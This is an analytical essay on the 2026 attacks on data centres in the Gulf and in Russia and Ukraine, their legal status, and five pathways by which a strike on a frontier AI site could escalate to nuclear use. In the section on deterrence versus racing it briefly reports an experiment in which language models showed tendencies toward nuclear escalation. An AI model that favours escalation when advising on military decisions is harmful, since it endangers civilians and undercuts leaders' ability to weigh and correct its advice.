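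## Attacks on data centres in 2026

In 2026, governments attacked data centres in two wars, one between Iran and the United States and Israel, the other between Russia and Ukraine. No site they hit is known to have hosted a frontier training run, but the attacks are the best evidence so far of how vulnerable data centres are, who suffers when one fails, and how the victim responds.

The 2026 attacks on data centres were not the first. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by CEOBS, a charity that studies the environmental effects of war, cites a Microsoft report that Ukrainian government data centres were among Russia's first cruise missile targets in 2022. Such attacks became much more common in 2026, and most of the targets were commercial.

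### Iran and the Gulf

Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates before dawn on March 1, the day after the war with Iran began, starting fires and knocking out banking apps across the region, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026). Iran also damaged an Amazon site in Bahrain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* dates that attack to March, but CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) dates it to April 30.

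The strikes caused fires and disrupted the power supply, and water from the fire-suppression systems damaged more equipment. In September, Amazon concluded that it could not restore the data and computing resources that customers had kept at two of the sites and nowhere else. Most customers were running again elsewhere by then, because they had backups or could copy data that was still accessible.

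A frontier developer could protect a half-trained model in the same way, by keeping copies at another site. But to continue the run, it would have to find many thousands of spare chips.

On July 21, Iran attacked the Bahrain site again. The United States also attacked a data centre in Iran, either before then or soon after. By early August, CNN had counted at least five sites in the region that one side or the other had hit.

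Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE, a 5-gigawatt campus planned outside Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco as partners. It would have roughly four times the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre today. The UAE is reportedly reviewing the plan. In mid-October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

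Iran's threat to Stargate is the closest any government has publicly come to threatening a frontier-size data centre. Most of the campus has not been built yet, so Iran was threatening an investment more than a training run.

### Russia and Ukraine

Russia began a new series of strikes on Ukrainian data centres in late September. On September 25 it hit a Kyiv office building that housed a site of the telecoms company Datagroup, and the next day it hit a site of another company, Cosmonova. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that Datagroup kept its services running from backup sites, while Cosmonova had to shut down and several television channels lost their broadcasts. *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* (Morales, 2026) reports that about 100,000 households lost their internet connection. The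 September 25 attack killed at least three people and injured seven, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026).

Ukraine responded in October with strikes on Yandex, Russia's nearest equivalent to Google, which runs a search engine, maps, taxis and cloud services. The table lists the main attacks in chronological order, based on the Meduza report, ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) and two other accounts below.

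| Date | Attacker | Site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 25 | Russia | Datagroup, Kyiv |
| September 26 | Russia | Cosmonova, Kyiv |
| October 8 | Ukraine | Yandex, Sasovo |
| October 9 | Ukraine | Yandex, Kaluga |
| October 10 | Russia | Tenet, an internet provider in Odesa, and a facility of UkrSibbank in Kyiv |
| October 11 | Ukraine | Yandex, Vladimir |
| October 14 | Ukraine | Sberbank, Balakovo (under construction) |
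| October 18 | Ukraine | A site serving the social network VKontakte, St Petersburg |
| October 19 | Russia | Datagroup |

The Sasovo and Vladimir sites shut down completely, and Kaluga lost part of its equipment (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). Payments, deliveries, ride-hailing and navigation failed in much of the country. Some courts reportedly postponed hearings because they could not reach their databases. The disruption also spread to other countries where Yandex operates, according to RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business*.

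The sites that Ukraine hit in October held roughly 11% of Russia's data centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). By November, Yandex had restored about 97% of the affected cloud data and had given up on recovering the rest. Most services were running again, but full repairs could take up to six months.

Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centres, but Ukraine hit three in four days, shutting down two and damaging part of the third. The company's planning was reasonable for accidents. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each site has a 1% chance of a serious accident in any given week, independently of the others. At least three of the six would then have accidents in the same week only about once in a thousand years. Attacks are not independent in this way, because whatever lets drones reach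 one site, such as thin air defences, probably lets them reach the others too. Spreading a frontier training run over three campuses therefore protects it much less against a war than against a power cut.

### What Russia did next

Russia responded with more strikes like those it was already carrying out. Two days after the attack on Sasovo, it hit the sites in Odesa and Kyiv, and on October 19 a ballistic missile destroyed a Datagroup site. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026) reports that no employees were hurt and that Datagroup again served its customers from backups.

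The attacks in the table could be read as a series of escalating retaliations, and this reading is fairly convincing for Ukraine. President Zelensky said that Russia had been hitting Ukraine's data centres and "we hit back" (Meduza, *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’*, 2026). The strikes on Yandex began about two weeks after Russia's September attacks.

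It is less convincing for Russia, which might have carried out its October strikes anyway. In the roughly two weeks to October 8, Russia had already damaged or destroyed data centres of at least eight Ukrainian companies. Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026), which adds up the Russian Defence Ministry's claims, counts five data centres hit on six occasions in the whole of October. The two counts use different methods, and Russian state media are not a reliable source on the war. Still, neither suggests that Russia attacked data centres more often after Ukraine hit Yandex.

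Vladimir Putin told a business audience on October 15 that Ukraine had made the first move and Russia was responding. The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026) takes this as a warning about the strikes on Yandex and Sberbank. Meduza's *‘They started it. We’re responding.’ Putin warns Ukraine over strikes* (2026) finds it unclear whether he meant those strikes or Russia's own attacks on Ukrainian data centres. He was answering a complaint about Ukrainian attacks on online retailers' warehouses, so he may have been talking about economic targets in general. If he meant data centres, he was wrong, because Russia had attacked them first.

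Both governments described their attacks as retaliation, and each could do so honestly by counting from a different first attack. An agreement to respond only in kind limits what a state may hit next, but it sets no point at which either side must stop.

Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, yet it struck data centres deep inside Russia, which has thousands of nuclear weapons. That arsenal evidently did not protect the sites, and Russia's response stayed conventional. But Russia had invaded Ukraine more than four years earlier and was already bombing its cities and power grid, so Ukraine had little left to lose by provoking it. Ukraine had also spent months hitting Russian oil refineries and warehouses, so data centres were one more kind of target in a long campaign. A first strike by China on the United States, or the reverse, would start from peace, so the attacker would have much more to lose.

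### Why they chose data centres

Iran justified the July attack on Bahrain by saying that Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence. Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In Responsible Statecraft, Muhammad Saad argues that Washington turned the Gulf's data centres into targets by using them for war. He cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to help identify targets in Iran. But Amazon's cloud has sites in many countries, so this does not show that the buildings Iran hit were used for that work.

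Economic pressure was probably at least as important. Iran had also attacked its neighbours' refineries, oil exports and tourist sites. Its Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including Nvidia and Palantir sites. The Gulf states had staked much of their future on AI and had agreed to give up Chinese technology to get American chips. Damaging that investment hurt both them and the United States, at little cost to Iran.

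The UAE and Bahrain suffered most of the direct damage, although Iran's conflict was mainly with the United States and Israel. Both Gulf states host American bases, so they already had a connection to the conflict. But a Dubai bank's app stopped working because Amazon had a contract with the Pentagon, and any country that hosts another country's computers faces the same kind of risk.

Russia's Defence Ministry said that the Ukrainian sites processed intelligence data for Ukraine's armed forces. It followed this with a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox", which suggests that cutting off civilians was at least part of the aim. The Ukrainian founder of the hosting company MiroHost thought Russia wanted to disrupt businesses and spread panic, and Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said it wanted to stop people receiving air-raid alerts. All of these explanations could be true,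 since a single building may carry military messages, television and alerts.

None of these governments has publicly said that it attacked a data centre to stop AI development. Journalists made that connection, as in Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026). Two of Yandex's three AI supercomputers were at Sasovo, and the Sberbank site was meant to be an AI hub. These targets are consistent with a plan to hurt Russian AI, but equally with a plan to disrupt everyday life, because Yandex ran its public services from the same sites.

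The attacks are not examples of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), but they suggest another reason a frontier site could be attacked. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all work for the Pentagon, and they also own or supply many of the largest AI sites. A country at war with the United States could use Iran's argument to justify bombing one, even if it had no concern about superintelligence. The US government would then have to work out whether the attacker was targeting a cloud provider or trying to stop the US AI programme.

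### How far the cases apply to frontier AI

The strikes support one premise of MAIM, that large data centres are easy to damage. They are big, they can't move, and even a small drone can cause lasting damage. Frontier sites have the same weaknesses on a larger scale. But Russia was short of air defences and had an enormous country to cover, and the Gulf sites were within easy reach of Iran. A site in Indiana is thousands of kilometres from any enemy, so an attacker would need long-range missiles or a way to bring weapons into the country.

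The effect on the AI race was small. Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet activist, told the Associated Press that the strikes set Russia far behind in AI, but it was already far behind. The damaged machines were 20-petaflop supercomputers, according to *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (Udinmwen, 2026). Each does roughly the work of a few hundred H100 chips, while Colossus 2 has the equivalent of more than a million.

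The loss is still serious for Russia because the supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, which are very hard to replace under export controls. American developers can order new chips, although they may have to wait. Export controls also apply to China, so a strike of the same size might delay a Chinese developer for longer than an American one, and China would have more reason to see it as an attempt to end its programme.

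A smaller incident in Lithuania is more relevant to misattribution than the main attacks, because nobody seriously doubted who had carried those out. According to reports that CEOBS cites, somebody tried to set fire to a data centre in Vilnius on October 18, and there were claims that Russia had commissioned the attack. The arsonists were probably after equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service, rather than the data centre. Lithuania belongs to NATO and was not at war. Both the culprit and the intended target were uncertain, and the same uncertainty would make a more damaging attack far harder to answer safely.

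O'Brien (2026), a historian of strategy, predicts in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* that states will attack data centres in conflicts short of war as they learn how important the centres are. The Vilnius case is slight evidence for this. If he is right, governments will become used to such attacks. They may then panic less over a damaged data centre, but a rival may also come to see damaging one as fairly ordinary.

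### The laws of war

No treaty deals specifically with data centres. The general rule is in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, which allows attacks only on military objectives. A building counts as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Russia, Ukraine, the UAE and Bahrain are parties to the Protocol. The United States and Iran never ratified it, but most lawyers regard the basic rule as binding on every state.

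A data centre that serves both an army and a bank can therefore be a lawful target. Data centres "don't carry a sticker", Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN, and military data may sit beside commercial data. The attacker must still take feasible precautions to check the target, and must call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it is unclear whether a normally civilian building has a military use, the Protocol requires the attacker to presume that it doesn't.

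Data centres make this weighing unusually difficult because the rules were written with deaths, injuries and broken buildings in mind. Lawyers disagree about whether data is an "object" that the law protects, and about how much weight to give lost services. If a strike kills nobody but stops card payments for a week, one lawyer may count almost no civilian harm and another may count a great deal.

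The attackers' reasons vary in strength. Iran's would be good if the Bahrain site handled American intelligence work, but a company's contract with the Pentagon does not make every building it owns a military objective. Russia would likewise have to justify its general claim about Ukrainian sites for each building. Zelensky's explanation is legally weak because the Protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine would need to show that Russian forces used the Yandex sites. They may well have done so, but Zelensky said he could not give details.

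Most states do not consider economic importance alone enough to justify an attack, but the United States accepts attacks on some economic targets that sustain an enemy's war effort. Applying the American view to data centres could expose American companies more than any others, since they own most of the largest AI sites.

A frontier training run would be even harder to classify. The word "purpose" covers intended future use, so a government at war could argue that its enemy was training a model for military use. It would also have to show that destroying the model offered a definite advantage, even though nobody yet knew what the model could do. Before a war has started, an attacker would first need a legal basis for using force at all, which a preventive attack usually lacks.

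### Siting, defence and insurance

Russia's digital ministry approved advice on protecting data centres from drones within weeks of the strikes on Yandex. The advice covers existing and planned data centres, whoever owns them, and sorts the critical ones into three categories with different standards, according to *«Ъ»: в Минцифры согласовали рекомендации по защите центров обработки данных от БПЛА* from the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва. It says that buildings should protect the computers, cooling and power supply from blast and fragments, and that operators should coordinate with the army, the emergency services and the National Guard. BFM.ru's *«Ъ»: Минцифры предложило рекомендации по защите ЦОД* (2026) reports that the advice for sites already in use suggests protection such as anti-drone nets.

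In July the Russian insurer VSK had already asked companies bidding to house its computers for a data centre resilient to drone attack, according to CNews' *Гигантский российский страховщик потребовал от ЦОД устойчивости к атакам БПЛА* (2026). Alexei Lukatsky, a security consultant, told the state outlet Вести.ru (*ЦОДы под прицелом*) that private companies could not legally buy counter-drone systems until recently, and that they have nobody who knows how to run an air defence.

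Nets give modest protection against drones but none against ballistic missiles. Unlike a bunker, they probably wouldn't alarm anyone. Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA told CNN that data centres are essentially giant warehouses full of expensive equipment, and that owners can do little to harden them against bombs.

Keeping copies of data elsewhere has worked better. Ukraine stored critical data in allied European countries before the strikes, and more Ukrainian companies moved data abroad in September. Russia requires its data to stay in the country, which gives the state more control but also puts all of it within reach of the same enemy. Yandex has since changed its default backup settings. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* (2026) reports that companies are looking for data centre space abroad because nearly 90% of Russia's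 cloud capacity is already in use.

A frontier developer would find foreign backups less attractive. A model's weights are easy to copy, and each extra backup gives thieves another chance to steal them. A government that considered the model vital to national security might forbid the developer to keep a copy abroad. It would then have the same problem as Russia.

Amazon has promised to replace its damaged equipment in the Gulf, but neither it nor its competitors can promise customers that Iran won't attack again. Insurance has become much more expensive. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh said that some insurers won't take on certain risks and that some clients are reconsidering whether to build. Even an insured company would bear part of the loss.

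Gulf governments still have plenty of money and remain committed to AI, so these doubts may only slow construction. If the doubts drive companies away, much of the computing power will probably go to the United States. That would put it further from Iranian drones but concentrate even more of the world's frontier AI in one nuclear-armed country, where an attack would be much more dangerous for everyone.

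## How a strike could lead to nuclear use

The attacks on data centres in 2026 did not lead to nuclear use, but none of them hit the United States or China. A strike on a frontier site in either country would probably also begin with conventional weapons, but there are five main ways it could lead a leader to decide to fire a nuclear weapon.

The table divides each pathway into links and grades the evidence for each link. "Strong" means that the same thing has happened before or that the physics is well understood. "Moderate" means that similar events or official documents suggest the link holds, and "weak" means that only argument supports it.

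| Pathway | How it starts | What follows | How it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown warhead | A state fires long-range conventional missiles at data centres (weak) | The victim's sensors cannot show what the missiles carry (strong) | The victim's leader orders a nuclear launch before they land (weak) |
| Retaliation | A nuclear power openly strikes another's data centres (weak) | The victim hits targets on the attacker's territory (moderate) | The losing side uses a nuclear weapon (weak) |
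| Shared systems | The strike, or the war after it, damages systems that nuclear forces rely on (moderate) | The victim thinks a nuclear attack is coming (moderate) | The victim uses nuclear weapons first (weak) |
| High-altitude burst | A state decides to explode a nuclear weapon above its rival (weak) | The burst disables electronics over a wide area (strong, but the extent is uncertain) | The victim answers with nuclear weapons (moderate) |
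| Fear for the deterrent | A government believes AI will soon expose its nuclear forces (moderate) | It puts those forces on alert or attacks the rival's AI projects (moderate) | It uses nuclear weapons while it still can (weak) |

The whole chain of events is much less likely than any single step in it. If each of three steps had a hypothetical one in five chance of following from the one before, the chance of all three happening would be one in 125. But the later steps could be much more likely in a crisis than they seem in peacetime, because a government that has just been attacked is quick to expect the worst.

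### What the three powers have declared

China has the clearest policy. It promises not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", according to the official texts in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), and it repeated the commitment in a white paper in November 2025. If China keeps this promise, an American conventional strike on a Chinese data centre will not lead to a nuclear response, however damaging the strike is. But the promise does not rule out nuclear use by mistake. China also reports that it is improving its early warning and "rapid response", and if its officers mistook a conventional missile for a nuclear one, they would believe that the United States had already used nuclear weapons first.

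The United States has made no such promise. The first Trump administration's 2018 review allowed nuclear use in "extreme circumstances", which could include a significant non-nuclear attack on the population, infrastructure or warning systems. President Biden's 2022 strategy kept the option but set "a very high bar for nuclear employment" (The Japan Times, 2022). In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that the first-term Trump policy "was very good", according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, reports that Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, confirmed in August that the declared policy would not change.

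An AI data centre is infrastructure, so a strike on one could fall under the American policy if the president considered it serious enough. A president seems unlikely to decide that one campus was worth a nuclear war, but this would be more plausible if the attack also killed many people, or if the president believed that it had settled who would dominate the next century.

Russia's conditions for nuclear use, issued in 2024, are the most permissive. Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack that creates a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territory. The conditions also include reliable data that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia, whatever their warheads; a massed launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones across its border; and an attack on state or military infrastructure that would disrupt its nuclear response. If a non-nuclear state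 attacks with a nuclear power's support, Russia counts both as attackers.

Russia has not used nuclear weapons even when this policy would allow it. Ukraine, with Western support, has sent large numbers of drones across the border, including those that hit the Yandex data centres, and Russia has replied with conventional weapons. The policy's conditions are best read as describing when Russia might use nuclear weapons, worded to leave opponents unsure whether it would. On paper, Russia is the country most likely to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons, but it has hardly any AI sites worth attacking. Most of those sites are in the United States, whose policy on nuclear use is vague.

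### A missile that might be nuclear

A Chinese missile would have to travel more than 10,000 km to reach a data centre in Indiana or Texas. Delaney's review of the debate about MAIM, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, notes that China's long-range DF-41 and DF-5B missiles do not seem to allow a strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear. Delaney thinks this might make China especially reluctant to use them.

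American satellites would detect the heat of the rocket motors within about a minute. Radars would later track the warheads and help estimate where they would land, but neither system could show whether the warheads were nuclear. The flight takes about half an hour, and officers need part of that time to assess the data and reach the president. The president may then have ten minutes or less to decide whether to launch America's land-based missiles before incoming warheads could destroy them. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast would leave even less time.

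A government that sees its rival preparing missiles has to guess whether they carry nuclear or conventional warheads. In *Is It a Nuke?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, James Acton (2020) warns that nuclear and conventional weapons are becoming harder to tell apart. He thinks the risk of misidentifying a weapon before it is launched is underappreciated.

Radar crews have mistaken a harmless rocket for a possible attack before. On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews thought it could be a missile from an American submarine, and officers activated the briefcase that President Boris Yeltsin could have used to authorise a nuclear launch. Within minutes they saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier,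 but the message had not reached the radar crews.

The 1995 incident is good evidence that a state could wrongly believe it was under nuclear attack, but not that it would respond by launching its own weapons. Yeltsin waited, and some specialists doubt that Russia came close to launching. Russia's relations with the West were also fairly good at the time, whereas a strike on a data centre would probably come during a crisis.

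The risk of nuclear use depends heavily on the number of missiles. The 2018 American review planned for 400 land-based missiles and 240 on submarines, so a president who saw five warheads coming could wait for them to land and still have almost the whole force left to retaliate with. A strike on hundreds of AI-related targets, which Mazarr thinks would be needed to cripple American AI, would look far more like the start of a nuclear war. So would a single missile heading for the data centres of northern Virginia, because they are within about 50 km of the Pentagon.

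### When each side strikes back

A government that had just lost a frontier AI data centre would be under great pressure to retaliate. The obvious target would be the attacker's data centres, and both governments could perhaps stop after that. But the victim might prefer to destroy the attacker's missiles before the attacker could fire more.

China's DF-26 missile can reach the American bases on Guam and can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton imagines American forces hunting down DF-26s that they wrongly believe to be conventional. If they succeeded, they would unintentionally destroy Chinese nuclear weapons, which he thinks China would see as extremely escalatory.

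In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon explains why a losing side might escalate. He compares a major war before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing the conventional fight can still raise its bid, so the outcome depends on how much each side cares as well as how strong it is.

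The danger of a fight over AI depends on what the US and Chinese governments believe is at stake. If China thought its survival was at stake and the United States thought it was protecting a commercial lead, the United States would probably stop escalating first. If both thought they faced permanent domination, neither would have an obvious point at which to stop.

Nuclear signals are also easy to misread. Perkovich (2026) describes the border clashes of March 1969 between the Soviet Union and China, the first direct fighting between states with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put its missile forces in the Far East on higher alert for several days. China had to guess whether the Soviet Union was preparing a launch, trying to frighten it, or protecting its missiles from an expected attack.

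The 1969 clashes ended without nuclear use, as did the fighting between India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025. That is encouraging, but three cases are too few to show that the risk is small. Even if each had carried a 30% chance of nuclear use, there would have been about a one-in-three chance that all three stayed conventional.

American officials now worry a good deal about this kind of escalation. According to Breaking Defense (2026), Colby told a conference in August that he feared a regional war with local nuclear use more than a mass attack on the United States. He wants a wider choice of limited nuclear options, which probably means more weapons with shorter ranges and smaller yields. Correll argues that these weapons would make an enemy less willing to use its own. They could also make a president more willing to use one, since doing so would no longer seem to mean the end of the world.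 There is no record to show which effect would be larger.

Liang adds that a 2022 report by Colby and a co-author recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on China's defence industry as well as its troops. If planners counted AI data centres as part of that industry, they could become nuclear targets.

### Damage to systems that nuclear forces need

Satellites, radars and communications networks often serve both nuclear and conventional forces. In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) argues that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly threaten these systems, even far from the battlefield. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) considers attacks on them in a conventional war. The attacker may only want to win that war, but the attacks also weaken the victim's control over its nuclear forces.

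*Escalation through Entanglement* identifies three ways such an attack could lead to nuclear use. In a crisis, the victim may fear that it will soon be unable to use its weapons. It may also mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike, because blinding the enemy's warning system would be a sensible first step in one. Acton calls the third the "damage-limitation window". A country that hopes to reduce the harm from a nuclear war, for example by shooting down missiles, needs working sensors to do it. If it is losing them, it may feel it has to act before they are gone.

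A strike on a data centre would damage such systems only if they depended on the site or on something nearby. Three kinds of dependence are plausible. A frontier site uses as much power as a city, so destroying its substation could black out the surrounding area, including military bases, although important bases have their own generators. The attack could cut communications cables that the armed forces also use. Or the building could hold military computing, since the largest American cloud companies all work for the Pentagon.

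None of these connections is known to reach nuclear command, and Fearon says that nuclear weapon systems must already be cut off from outside networks to a significant degree. But the connection could become closer. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose paper describes data centres as targets for sabotage, also write that careful use of AI in military command and control is increasingly essential. If armies follow this advice and run the AI at commercial data centres, a strike meant to delay a training run could disable part of an army's command system.

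For now, the danger would come mostly from the war that followed a strike. The war in Ukraine has provided a partial test. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a radar at Armavir that Russia uses to detect incoming nuclear missiles, and in June 2025, drones smuggled deep into Russia destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia could have argued that these attacks met its published conditions for using nuclear weapons, but it did not use them. This is moderately reassuring, but Russia had no reason to expect a nuclear attack from Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons. It would have more reason to fear one after an American attack on the same radar.

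*Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) calls a conflict between two nuclear-armed great powers unlikely but not unimaginable. A more precise estimate is difficult because no such war has ever happened.

### A nuclear burst high above the country

Unlike in the other pathways, the attacker here uses a nuclear weapon from the start. A nuclear explosion far above the atmosphere causes no blast on the ground, but its radiation knocks electrons out of the air below, and these produce an electromagnetic pulse. The pulse can damage electronics and power lines over an area the size of a continent.

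In July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 km above the Pacific. Streetlights failed in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away, and several satellites stopped working. Delaney writes that a few such explosions over the United States could set AI development back by years, and that American defences probably could not stop every missile.

The estimate of years is much less certain than the physics. Nobody has tested such a pulse on a modern data centre, and owners could shield equipment or keep spares. The decision to attack in this way is the least plausible part of the scenario. China would have to break its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. American officers would see nuclear missiles approaching and could not know that they were meant to explode in space. Even if they waited, the burst could disable satellites they needed to find out what was happening. Delaney lists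 six kinds of attack on AI projects in order of severity and puts this one last because it is the most extreme and the least likely.

A nuclear electromagnetic pulse would mainly appeal to a desperate government that could not find the training run it feared, because the pulse would hit hidden and visible sites alike. It would also hit hospitals, water pumps and telephone networks, so the victim would hardly treat it as a limited attack on AI.

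### Fear of losing the deterrent

A nuclear power might also act because it expects AI to make its weapons useless. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI that reveals the positions of submarines, finds every mobile missile launcher or provides a nearly perfect missile defence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that even the impression of such abilities could undermine deterrence. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI would give the United States that much power, but warn that its rivals might accept a risk of nuclear war to escape what they saw as a threat to their existence.

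Such a government's nuclear weapons still work today, and so do its rival's, so firing them would bring about the disaster it fears. It has better options, such as building more submarines, sending its mobile launchers out of their bases, or attacking the rival's data centres with conventional weapons. It could also prepare to launch as soon as its sensors reported an attack. That would protect its missiles from a surprise strike but leave less time to discover that an alarm was false. The main danger from this fear may therefore be that it makes the government more likely to launch nuclear weapons by mistake.

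Fearon thinks this fear is mistaken because he expects AI to provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence. To disarm an opponent, the attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same time, and nobody could rehearse the thousands of steps involved.

In a hypothetical case where AI gives the attacker a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is only about 37%. If even one survives, the attacker could lose a city.

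The defender would also keep making the problem harder, for example by adding decoys, moving its launchers at random and disconnecting their communications more thoroughly. Fearon passes on a suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, countries could put missile submarines in large lakes such as Lake Baikal, where enemy ships can't hunt them. A missile shield would not be enough either, because a state could deliver weapons in other ways. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

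This is a convincing case against expecting deterrence to collapse suddenly. But Fearon accepts that AI could weaken existing forces before their owners adapt them, which could cause an arms race or make both sides more nervous in a crisis. He also admits that he has no good answer if AI could manipulate the people who run a country's nuclear forces.

Patell and Guest propose that the United States reduce the fear by showing that it would not use AI to threaten another country's survival. For example, it could write respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules that govern its models' behaviour. They concede that such promises are hard to believe if everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. But a rival that is unsure of this may need only a little reassurance to hold back.

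### Why the first strike may never come

Fear of nuclear war also discourages attacks that could lead to one. Delaney argues that China may reasonably expect fierce retaliation for any physical attack on American soil, and that nuclear deterrence has so far prevented major direct wars between nuclear rivals. China would also have trouble convincing the United States that its only aim was to stop an AI project, because AI is so closely tied to the economy and the armed forces. Delaney expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate.

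Delaney also gives rough probabilities for how sabotage might affect the AI race. There is about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, there is a 60% chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives

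0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252,

or about 25%. This is Delaney's estimate of the chance that the dynamics of mutual sabotage slow AI development by at least six months. It is not a probability of nuclear war. In the outcome that it counts, the United States gives way and the crisis ends.

The more dangerous outcome is that China attacks and the United States does not back down. On the same figures, the probability of this is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%. That isn't the probability of nuclear war either, because most of these attacks would be cyberattacks or sabotage, and the United States could respond by improving its security and carrying on.

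All these figures are personal judgements. One reader of Delaney's review put the chance of low-level Chinese sabotage at about 95% and of direct strikes at about 20%. That difference matters more for nuclear risk than the 25% figure, because nearly every pathway to nuclear use begins with a direct strike or a war already under way.

### Deterrence or racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find nuclear risk both in MAIM, a policy of threatening data centres, and in a policy where each country develops AI as fast as it can and threatens nobody. Under MAIM, a government might fire missiles at the wrong data centre and risk a nuclear war. They also think AI could make computer systems and buildings much harder to sabotage, which would leave MAIM dependent on missiles alone.

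An AI race also creates nuclear risk because governments have less time to calm a crisis or negotiate limits, and they adopt autonomous weapons and AI advisers before they understand them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an experiment in which language models showed worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation. If AI speeds up military decisions, leaders have less time to notice an error.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say which policy carries the higher nuclear risk, and they prefer international cooperation to either. That seems right on present evidence. In practice, the two policies may also be harder to separate, because governments that threaten each other's projects will probably keep racing wherever they think they can avoid attack. They would then face some of the nuclear risk of each policy.

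### Remote sites, hotlines and advance notice

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large AI data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with many of their missile silos. A strike would then kill fewer people, and the victim would have less reason to respond with greater force. Delaney adds that the sites should be separate from important military and civilian infrastructure. A remote site with its own power plant would be particularly useful, because an attacker could disable it without cutting off anyone else's electricity.

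Planners should keep frontier data centres away from nuclear forces as well as from cities. America's land-based nuclear missiles are in thinly populated parts of Montana, North Dakota, Wyoming, Nebraska and Colorado, and a missile aimed at a data centre there could look like an attack on the silos. China has built silos near Ordos in Inner Mongolia, the same region as Huawei's Horinger site. Stargate's Abilene site is in the same small Texas city as Dyess Air Force Base, which the Air Force has chosen as a future home for the B-21, a bomber that can carry nuclear weapons.

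Building data centres in remote areas makes each strike less dangerous, but it could also make strikes more likely. A government that would never bomb Memphis might be willing to bomb an isolated campus in the desert.

A hotline lets leaders talk directly in an emergency. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline could help a great deal if a data centre burned down by accident, or if a third country sabotaged it and both governments wanted to avoid blaming each other. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a private channel to China for similar reasons.

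A hotline is much less useful once missiles are in the air. The attacker could say its missiles were conventional, but it would say the same if they were nuclear, and the victim could not check. A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

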